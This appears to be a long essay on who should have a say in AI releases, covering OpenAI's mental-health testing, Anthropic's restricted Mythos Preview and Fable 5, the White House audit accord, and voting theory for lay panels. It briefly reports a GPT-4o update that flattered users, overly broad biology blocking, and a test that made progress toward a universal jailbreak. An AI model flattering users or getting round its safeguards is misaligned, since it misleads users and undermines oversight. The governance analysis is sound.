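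OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while it was still working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The update that drew on the clinicians' work came out on 3 October, so for about two months people in distress used a version without those improvements. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. This gives the clinicians some influence over later launches, though OpenAI did not say what test result would block one. Its own testers had already learned in April 2025 that their doubts alone might not be enough to stop a launch.

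Clinicians can have more influence when their own hospital runs the system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool for searching and summarising patients' records. An evaluation of its discharge summaries showed that Scout should keep the practitioner's wording about medicines and never calculate doses. The hospital built both rules into the whole system, so they also protected patients in other departments. But senior leaders set the training requirements and controlled access to the tool.

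A binding rule that ties release to test results could be fairly simple. Before testing begins, the hospital and its clinicians would agree on what counts as a severe fault, such as advice that could kill or permanently injure a patient. When a tester found one, a second clinician would repeat the prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the second clinician confirmed the fault, the hospital could not release the assistant until the responsible official had answered in writing. The official could report that the developer had fixed the fault and the testers had tried again, report that the hospital had blocked that use, or accept the risk and explain why.

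Under this rule, testers could delay a release but not veto it, which seems right given how much experts disagree. A psychiatrist who wants every reply to say that it comes from an AI could make the developer explain why its replies don't, but could not keep chatbots that don't off the market. The rule's main weakness is that an official in a hurry could sign a two-line answer, so someone outside the project should see both the testers' finding and the official's answer.

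*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that could do part of this job. Outside assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to its end users and affected communities, compare the system with a list of good practices, and write a standard report with recommendations. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. They intend the review to be constructive and potentially voluntary, so a hospital would need its own rule to block a release when a finding goes unanswered.

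### Clinicians are not their patients

Doctors who test a hospital assistant are its future users, but it also affects patients, whose interests can differ from theirs. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which cancer doctors judged GPT-4's draft replies to simulated patient messages. The doctors thought the drafts made their work more efficient in 120 of 156 cases, but they also saw a risk of severe harm in 11 cases and of death in one. Patients bear most of the risk from a tool that saves doctors time. They might accept that risk to get an answer the same evening instead of three days later, but a panel of doctors can't establish whether they would.

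The published descriptions of the medical exercises do not mention recruiting anyone to speak as a patient. In OpenAI's case, the people in distress were the users, and the clinicians were outside experts who had treated people like them. The clinicians' experience is valuable, but it comes mainly from people who sought treatment, and some people who confide in a chatbot have never seen a therapist.

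People who have used a chatbot during a crisis could help answer some questions on which the psychiatrists disagreed. One of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Former users could describe what they did after such a reply, and whether a reminder that they were talking to an AI led them to seek help or put them off. Organisers would have to protect them, since the work involves reading distressing material, and might start with people who have recovered. The decider would learn from their accounts how a reply that looks safe to a psychiatrist affects the person who receives it, though the accounts would not settle how large a risk is acceptable.

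## Frontier model releases: speed, secrecy and who counts as affected

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Nearly everyone who uses a computer had a stake in that choice, which makes it hard to give the public a say. Some of the evidence was also too dangerous to publish, and nine weeks later Anthropic was selling a comparable model to the public.

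### Why Anthropic held the model back

With almost no human help, Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted programme, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

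A program's maintainers can use such a discovery to fix it, and a criminal can use it to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and tests, gives this double use as the main reason for withholding the model. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that it did so from general caution about what a fluent text generator might do. Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and a list of flaws as evidence.

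Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

Before the launch, outside groups, including government bodies, had tested the model, many partners had used it for several weeks, and Anthropic had discussed it with US officials. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company later consulted the partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government about adding more organisations. Neither announcement mentions consulting people who depend on the software but don't maintain it, such as hospital patients or bank customers.

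### How access changed

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff began using an early version |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations received access |
| By 1 May | The White House opposed adding about 70 more |
| 2 June | Anthropic added about 150, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to everyone |
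| 12 June | A US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply |

The US government was the only outsider shown to have the power to stop a release. It objected in the spring because of security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint" and that talks on adding organisations were continuing (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). A month later, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to. The objection came from an anonymous official and the talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell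 whether the objection was sound or what resolved it.

In June the government went much further. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early with separate government approval. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the wait for everyone else at 19 days.

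### Who has a stake

Nobody has a list of the people a general-purpose model affects, and there may be a great many. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Fable 5 affected different people again. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but in Fable 5 separate AI systems called classifiers watch for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect differed greatly between users. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, whereas a biologist would get the weaker model for most professional questions, because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all of biology for the time being. It accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

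Anthropic also began keeping all business traffic on these models for 30 days to help it detect attacks. A solicitor who pastes a client's letter into Fable 5 can read the new policy and decide whether to accept it, but the client probably never hears of the policy.

No single panel could speak for the biologist, the client and the customers of a water company. But a release of this kind involves several smaller decisions, and the group affected by each is easier to identify. Hospitals and water companies could say who should get the model first, researchers could say how many harmless requests a classifier may block, and people whose records businesses hold could say how long a developer may keep those records. They could answer these questions without learning how to break into a computer.

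### Can a panel keep up?

Frontier models follow one another quickly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview when its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months old. Fable 5 came 63 days later. Its successor, Fable 5.1, arrived 84 days after Fable 5, on 1 September, if the date in *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, is right.

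The public exercises and formal advice described in earlier sections took these lengths of time:

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Australian jury on medical AI | 18 days |
| Irish jury on medical AI | 12 weeks |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council, first presentation to advice | Several months |
| FDA committee, briefing material to meeting | Two to three weeks |

The two jury figures exclude the time spent recruiting members and preparing evidence, which probably added months. If Anthropic had convened a jury on the day it announced Mythos Preview, with members already chosen, and the jury had taken as long as the Irish one, it would have finished on 30 June, three weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The speed objection is therefore correct if each release requires a new panel.

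The objection about speed is much weaker against a standing panel, whose members serve for several years and learn the basics once. The FDA works this way, which is why its advisers need only a few weeks with a particular drug. At that pace, a standing panel could have held at least two rounds between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had already said it wanted to release a public version eventually, so the panel could have used the first round to consider what safeguards that version would need and the second to consider whether Fable 5 had them.

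The panel might not delay a release any further. Goryachev, a writer on business and technology, describes a voluntary US framework, completed by early August, under which developers allow up to 30 days of testing before public release. The panel could meet during that period and read the testers' results as they arrived.

Members who serve for years may come to think like the company whose models they review. They get to know its staff and may start to treat its usual practices as the only realistic ones. Replacing a third of the members each year would help, though it would also mean losing some experience. Having someone other than the company choose and pay them would help too.

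A standing panel still could not examine every update, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. The developer's own estimate of a change's size is a poor guide, since OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update that flattered users to be fairly subtle. Anthropic's safety policy contains a more useful test. When the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publicly explain how the new model changes the risks. Models that meet this test could also go to the panel automatically.

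Fable 5 was important mainly because of whom it reached, so greater ability should not be the only reason to send a release to the panel. A release could also qualify if it opens a powerful model to a new group, removes a safeguard or changes what the developer does with people's data. Mythos Preview, the June expansion and Fable 5 would all have qualified, but a repair to a faulty button would not. Members could receive a short monthly list of the updates in between and ask to review the few that worried them, though they would miss some harmful ones.

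### What waiting costs

A German office that waits two months for an AI assistant mostly just gets a convenience later, but a hospital that waits that long for a tool to find security holes in its records system may be hacked in the meantime.

By early June, eight weeks after the launch, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 25 per partner per week. If the 150 organisations that joined in June found flaws at the same rate, a two-week delay would have postponed roughly 7,500 discoveries (150 × 25 × 2).

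The delay would have postponed fewer repairs than discoveries, because Anthropic reports that people now find flaws faster than they can check, report and fix them. If each new organisation could fix only five a week, the same delay would have postponed 1,500 repairs. Without the delay, the other 6,000 flaws would have been found but would still be waiting to be fixed.

For the general release, delay had the opposite effect. Each week without public access gave defenders another week to repair their software before attackers could use the model. That advantage would not last, since in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. A two-week review would take up 4% to 8% of that period.

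So a panel should not delay access for defenders who need it urgently and whose use the developer can supervise. It could review that access while they work, and advise on the wider release before it happens. A single yes-or-no decision on both would force the panel to choose between leaving hospitals exposed and giving everyone the tool.

The June suspension showed that delay also has drawbacks after release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers who lost access to the models. Frustration is weak evidence of harm, and nobody seems to have counted the attacks or repairs that the 19-day suspension affected. But the order took effect with almost no warning, and even a day's notice would have let a security team finish an urgent repair.

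### What has to stay secret

A developer that published every flaw its model found would help criminals. Anthropic described some flaws that maintainers had already repaired, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text.

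The secrecy objection is convincing about these details, but a panel would rarely need them. To judge whether the public should have Mythos Preview, members would need to know roughly how many serious flaws remained open, how long repairs take, how easily a beginner could use the model to attack someone, and how often the safeguards fail. Anthropic published a good deal of this. In its account of the Fable 5 launch, it disclosed that an outside bug hunt of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

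The exact method the British testers used could matter to a panel, because an easy trick is more worrying than one that takes an expert a month. But publishing the method would help attackers, so the panel would need members with permission to see evidence like this.

### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic assesses its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Specialists test a model and write up their findings, and colleagues comment. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then makes what the system card calls the "ultimate determination" of how the model changes the company's view of the risks.

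Earlier versions of the policy focused on whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold and needed a particular set of protections. Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept thresholds but given more weight to an overall assessment of risk. This may describe the risks better, because a model just below a threshold can still be dangerous, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to influence or check. People can argue in advance about where a threshold should be, as they could have in Amsterdam, but they can't easily challenge a judgement that one executive hasn't made yet. Anthropic concedes that its assessments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective judgement.

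According to a footnote in the system card, this policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and the assessment concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Another company with the same rules and test results could have put the model on sale. Anthropic chose to hold it back, and did not name the person or committee that made the choice in its description of the release process.

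Outsiders contribute evidence to Anthropic's process. Government bodies and other groups test the models, and paid workers on online platforms compare replies and try to provoke failures. None of them has a vote, and as Anthropic describes the process, nobody in it represents affected people.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

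| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
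| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Neither account of the accord includes a role for users or the public. None of the four layers determines whether a model is released. An auditor could confirm that Fable 5's classifiers block what Anthropic wants them to block without asking whether it was fair to shut out biologists, or whether the public should have the model yet.

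The companies choose their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells AI audits and has a commercial interest in the answer. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms in similar words.

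The companies could still give affected people a role in this structure without rewriting the accord. The board committee could hear from a standing panel before each major release, and the auditor could check whether the company had answered each of the panel's objections in writing. This is ordinary audit work and would not require the auditor to decide who was right.

### Who gets the model first

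Restricted access gave the chosen organisations an advantage, because they could search their own products for flaws with a tool their smaller competitors did not have. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. *Who Governs Project Glasswing?*, on the website of the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, criticises the launch announcement for not explaining who controls the tool or who sees the results.

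Anthropic also gained power. It knew of thousands of ways into other people's computers, and Mowshowitz notes that it could in theory have used them. There is no sign that it did, but the public had to rely on the restraint of a company it could not question, and on a government that negotiated in private over who else could have the model.

The reply on security grounds is that somebody had to get access first, and that a wider or slower selection would have exposed more people. Repairs to Windows, Linux or the iPhone protect millions of users who never hear about them, so giving the tool to a few large suppliers can help many people outside those companies. The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's handling as public-spirited. Simon Willison, a programmer, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off",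 and his view carries some weight because he did not get access himself.

This reply justifies a short list, but not keeping the reasons for the choice private. Anthropic could have published the criteria for joining without telling attackers anything useful, and it might have chosen better with outside advice. Anthropic has said that the first group did not represent power, water, health care and communications well, and it added organisations from all four sectors in June. A panel that included a hospital manager and someone from a water company would very likely have pointed out these gaps in April. It is unclear how much the eight-week delay mattered, since hospitals also run software that the first partners were already repairing.

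The programme that Anthropic opened in October addresses part of the criticism by letting security teams apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still sets the conditions. In April, the company suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually take over its large cybersecurity projects. That body could also choose who gets access. It would need members from outside industry and government, because otherwise the decision would be shared only among groups that already have power.

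### Cleared representatives, published reasons and later review

A compromise would let a few representatives see the secret evidence, require the developer to publish its reasons, and require another review after release. FDA patient representatives already read confidential company data under federal ethics rules. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asks reviewers inside and outside the company whether the redacted parts should stay secret, which they can judge only by seeing them.

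However, requiring security clearance would narrow the choice of representatives. The June order barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they worked at Anthropic, so a panel member from Kenya or Germany could not have tried Fable 5 that month, although the flaws were in software used worldwide. Officials might also refuse clearance to the campaigners whom affected people trust most. A larger panel without clearance could set the conditions for release, and a small cleared group could then report whether the secret evidence meets them.

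Cleared members could not fully explain their advice to the people they speak for, but they could publish their conclusion and every reason that contains no dangerous detail. They could also use Anthropic's method and publish a hash of their full advice on the day they give it. Once maintainers had fixed the flaws, the panel would release the text, and anyone could confirm that neither the members nor the company had changed it since.

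A duty to publish reasons would have been useful in June, when a panel entitled to a written answer could have asked Anthropic what had changed between two statements about its safeguards. On 2 June the company wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called "robust enough for a general release". The last tests may have finished that week, or the company may have come to accept a lower standard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how far the company had moved since April, when it considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

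Three days after the release, the government imposed its export controls because of concerns about those same safeguards, and it lifted them within three weeks. Two well-informed parties had disagreed about whether the model was safe enough to sell, and neither had to explain its position to the people who would bear the consequences. The order does not prove that the safeguards were too weak.

Review after release can be effective when a model runs on computers belonging to its developer or the developer's cloud partners. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, so a panel that found a serious fault a month after release could ask for the same. The panel could not undo harm already done, so the riskiest abilities need to be examined before release. People who download a model can also keep their copies whatever the panel later decides, so a panel can only keep a downloadable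 model from the public by reviewing it before release.

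## Who has a claim to decide, and how to turn it into a release rule

Anyone who proposes a panel to advise on frontier models assumes that people outside the company have some claim to take part in its decision. Political philosophers often base that claim on the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, define as the idea that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. They trace it to a maxim of Roman law and report that most of the contributors to their book would apply it to companies as well as governments. The principle would give welfare applicants a claim over a fraud algorithm and patients a claim over screening software. But it is hard to list everyone who has a claim.

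### Who counts as affected

If a doctors' surgery replaces its receptionist with an AI system, she loses her job, but if it keeps her, nothing changes for her. Whether the decision affects her therefore depends on the outcome, yet the surgery has to know who may take part before it decides.

The agenda causes a similar problem, because whoever sets it would also be choosing the voters. While the surgery's partners are only considering whether to buy the system, the people with a stake are the staff and patients. If they also consider spending the money on a nurse for the local school, parents have a stake too, including those whose doctor is elsewhere.

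The political philosopher Robert Goodin offered a solution in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates his proposal to give the vote to everyone who would probably be "affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The list of voters then no longer depends on the outcome or on who sets the agenda. But nearly everybody could be affected by some possible option, and Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone in the world would therefore be entitled to vote on everything. He recognises that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

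Goodin argues that including people with no stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and so won't change the result. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. Suppose 100 welfare applicants vote 60 to 40 against an algorithm, and 10,000 residents with no stake vote as if by coin toss. The residents will often produce a lead of 50 or 100 votes either way, far more than the applicants' lead of 20. The applicants' majority would lose about 42% of the time.

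The principle also gives a claim to people who should not have one. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's marriage proposal. Her answer affects Sherlock, but he has no right to help her choose it. Similarly, an investor who has bet on a rival company has no right to vote on OpenAI's next launch. Fung and Gray describe narrower versions of the principle that count only especially important interests. For AI, whether people can avoid the system also seems relevant, since ChatGPT's users can stop using it but welfare applicants can't avoid the system that handles their claims.

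People with a claim may not all deserve an equal say in the decision. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways of weighting votes. Under one, the more a decision affects someone, the more their vote counts. Another, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A welfare applicant could then use most of it on the fraud algorithm and none on the city's parking app.

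The second method spares officials from measuring how much each person is affected, but it disadvantages people who face many systems at once. Someone who claims welfare, rents public housing and is looking for work may have to divide their votes among three algorithms, while a better-off neighbour can put all their votes into one.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, rejects the search for a single rule. She argues that the all-affected principle and its main rivals all fail as general answers to who should decide, but often identify something that matters to how the decision should be made. For example, an applicant's interest in avoiding a needless home visit may oblige the city to count such visits and answer objections, but not to give the applicant a vote. This seems right but incomplete. Being affected gives a person a strong claim to be heard, but a claim to a binding say needs a further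 reason, such as having no way to avoid the system and no other way to hold the decider to account.

### The case against democratising AI

*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in the profits, and have a say in how it is governed. These aims can conflict, because a public that controlled AI might choose to restrict access to it.

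The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the last of these aims when it means involving more people in more decisions. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- AI does not need broad participation to make it legitimate.
- Participation would duplicate institutions that already exist.
- It uses a lot of resources, and this leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
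- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it.

The first objection rests on the view that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may produce worse decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain this view in *Beyond Participatory AI* before they reply to the objection. Coercive power over people could justify participation, as could pervasive effects on their lives or their involvement in a cooperative system. In Himmelreich's view, AI adds none of these. For example, a welfare office could send investigators to people's homes long before it had an algorithm, so the coercion comes from the office.

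To illustrate the third objection, if a city relies on volunteers who can spare several evenings, a retired resident will have more influence than an applicant with two jobs and small children. Paying participants and providing childcare would help, but would add to the cost.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Amsterdam's experience partly supports him, because its elected councillors could have controlled Smart Check if officials had involved them earlier. His objection about duplication is much weaker for private companies. No elected body decided whether OpenAI should launch its flattering update or retire GPT-4o, so a users' panel would not have duplicated such a body's work.

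Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is expensive and that not everybody should take part. They want representative groups to do so instead. But they dispute the claim about coercion, because people can no longer opt out of AI as a whole once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. That is largely true, but it justifies only some form of public control, which Himmelreich also wants. Few people can opt out of electricity either, and most countries control it through laws and regulators without giving customers a vote on each power station.

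Their argument about arbitrary power is better. The subjects of a kind dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that the kindness will last. A developer that consults people voluntarily has similar power over them, since it chooses whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop asking. OpenAI's well-being council and the company-funded public forums all depended on this kind of goodwill.

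Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want participation to have "teeth". The law would require developers to work with an independent person or body trained in involving affected groups. That person or body would suggest whom to include and check what the developer did with the participants' views. The developer would have to disclose those views and its response, which participants could contest. But a developer could follow every step and still release a system that all the participants opposed, unless the law also gave someone the power to stop the release. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that real control would require the power to refuse a system at the outset.

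They also want to change who owns AI, because the owners of the data and computing power decide what to build. One model is the platform cooperative, an online service that its workers or users own together. Another is public ownership at the most local practical level, though they concede that nobody has yet worked out a clear route to it. Members of a cooperative could vote directly on a release, but nonmembers could not, so if recruiters jointly owned the software that ranks job applicants, the applicants would still have no say.

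Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

### Would a panel get the facts right?

Many people accept companies' control over AI because only the companies seem to have the know-how, money and speed to compete, according to an essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 offers a way to examine the argument about know-how.

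Suppose 15 people vote on whether a system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace. Each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly *k* voters are right is C(15, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(15 − *k*), where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 15. Adding these chances for *k* from 8 to 15 gives the chance that the majority is right, about 79%.

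The effect also works in reverse:

| Each member's chance of being right | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 45% | 35% | 16% |

Voting makes a panel more accurate than its individual members if they are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time. Nobody has measured which is true of lay panels that judge AI systems, and it probably varies with the question and the briefing.

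Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that the theorem applies to experts too. If three experts are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. A lay panel whose members are each right 60% of the time would need about 25 people to do as well. A panel of that size is manageable, but the estimate holds only if the lay members' errors are independent.

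Votes are rarely independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even people who vote secretly and never speak to each other can make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. Suppose all 15 members read the same briefing, which is sound three times out of four. Each member is right 70% of the time with a sound briefing and 30% of the time with a misleading one, which is still 60% overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But the majority is right only about 72.5% of the time, compared with 79% if the votes were independent. Adding members could never raise that above 75%, because a bigger panel would just follow the briefing more reliably.

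A panel would therefore gain more from a second source of evidence than from another 50 members, especially if the first source is the developer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves people's judgement by giving them more information, but it can also spread an error. Members could reduce that risk by writing down their own views before they talk and voting secretly afterwards.

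Shared evidence can mislead experts as well, and choosing the experts is difficult. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but questions whether anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. If no one can, he argues, the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by those chosen. Choosing experts is even harder for a new AI model, because many of the people who know it best work for the company that wants to release it.

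### Which risks are acceptable

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. There is a correct answer to whether an algorithm wrongly flags more than 3% of eligible applicants, even if nobody knows it yet. But deciding whether 3% is too many requires weighing needless investigations against the benefits of finding errors.

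Some philosophers believe that questions of this kind also have correct answers, in which case the theorem could apply in principle. But nobody could check whether the members were right more often than chance, so in practice the theorem gives no reason to prefer either experts or applicants over the other.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that some supporters of participation also risk contradicting themselves. These supporters often start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right, so they cannot comfortably rely on a theorem that assumes there is a right answer. A better argument is that a rule nobody can prove correct may still be legitimate if the people who must live with it helped choose it. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this argument fully succeeds, and suspect that neither experts nor affected people are enough on their own.

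For a welfare algorithm, this suggests that statisticians should estimate how often it wrongly flags people, and applicants should help decide what error rate is acceptable. Lack of expertise is a strong reason not to ask applicants to estimate the error rate, but a weak reason not to ask how many needless home visits they would tolerate. Experts can also disagree about values, which was part of why the psychiatrists wanted different things from a chatbot.

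The two jobs cannot be kept entirely apart, because applicants need the experts' figures before they choose a limit. An applicant who would accept a system only if it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of eligible applicants might change her mind on learning that caseworkers wrongly flag 5%. If the city rejected a system with a 4% rate, 500 of every 10,000 eligible applicants would face a needless investigation instead of 400.

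### Setting the threshold before development

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a procedure that divides the work in roughly this way. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. It has three steps that bear on release:

1. The people affected decide whether AI should be used for the purpose at all. They can simply refuse.
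2. If their consent depends on how well the system works, they agree on what to measure and set binding thresholds before development begins.
3. When the developer has built and tested the system, they judge whether it has met the thresholds.

Each new use needs its own authorisation. A city could not use an algorithm for housing just because applicants had approved it for welfare.

Fixing thresholds this early makes them harder to relax later, but people have to choose what to measure before they have seen the system. They may overlook a harm that appears only in testing, as Amsterdam overlooked the effect on full-time parents. The rule should therefore let them add a measure if tests reveal a new kind of harm, but not relax the existing thresholds.

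The choice of measures can be unfair to a minority. Suppose nine representatives must choose three measures. Six of them support the overall rate of wrongful flags, the number of genuine errors found and the waiting time. The other three, all single parents, support only the rate of wrongful flags among single parents. If the three most popular measures win, the single parents' measure is left out. Bachmann and colleagues recommend voting methods for choosing several items at once, some of which give each group a share in proportion to its size. Under a proportional method, the single parents would get one of the three measures because they are a third of the representatives.

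Bachmann and colleagues have not tested their theoretical proposal on a real system. They also do not specify who the affected people are, and they would use a democratic process to decide each group's relative weight. But somebody has to decide who takes part in that process, which is the same problem the all-affected principle faces. In practice, a law or an elected council would have to appoint the first panel.

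### Nine answers and one number

An invented example shows how a panel could set one of the thresholds. A city asks nine representatives for the highest share of eligible applicants that its welfare algorithm may wrongly flag. They answer 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8 and 10%. The mean is 4%, and the median, or middle answer, is 3%.

Now the last representative, who badly wants the system, says 50% instead of 10%. That one answer more than doubles the mean, to 8.4%, while the median stays at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median because they limit the influence of extreme answers and of people who exaggerate to get their way.

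The median also gives the other members no reason to exaggerate. Suppose one of them wants 2%. If the city used the mean, she could say 0% and pull the result down from 4% to about 3.8%. With the median, saying 0% would change nothing, because her answer is already below the middle. She could change the median only by naming a figure above 3%, which would move it further from what she wants. If she said 6%, for instance, it would rise to 5%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to members who want more than 3%, and the member who said 3% already has the result he wants.

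Honesty is the best strategy only if each member has one favourite figure and likes the result less the further it moves from that figure in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and not everyone has them. A member who said 5% might think that a system with a stricter limit would find too few errors to be worth running, and that the city should then have no system at all. Her second choice would be 0%, and she would prefer 2% to 3% because a tighter limit makes the city more likely to give up on the system. She could therefore gain by falsely answering 0%, which would lower the median from 3% to 2%.

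When the panel sets several thresholds, members may also do better by not answering honestly. Two members might, for example, agree to support each other's preferred thresholds. And if the panel sets each threshold separately, it may choose a combination that no system can meet, such as very few wrongful flags and a very high share of errors found. Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on choosing measures and thresholds together while guaranteeing fairness.

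The median also satisfies only a bare majority, since five of the nine members find 3% acceptable and four think it too high. The city could instead require at least six members to accept the limit, which would lower it to 2%. If all nine had to accept it, the strictest member would set the limit at 0%, which hardly any useful system could meet.

Whoever appoints the panel can also shift the result. If the city added two representatives who answered 0% and 1%, the median would fall from 3% to 2% without anyone changing their mind or lying.

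### When the result is close

The city adopts the 3% limit and tests the finished algorithm on 200 eligible applicants. It wrongly flags four of them, or 2%, but 200 people are too few to be sure that the true rate is within the limit. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.5% to 5%. A system that wrongly flagged 4% of all eligible applicants would do at least this well in a test of 200 about one time in ten.

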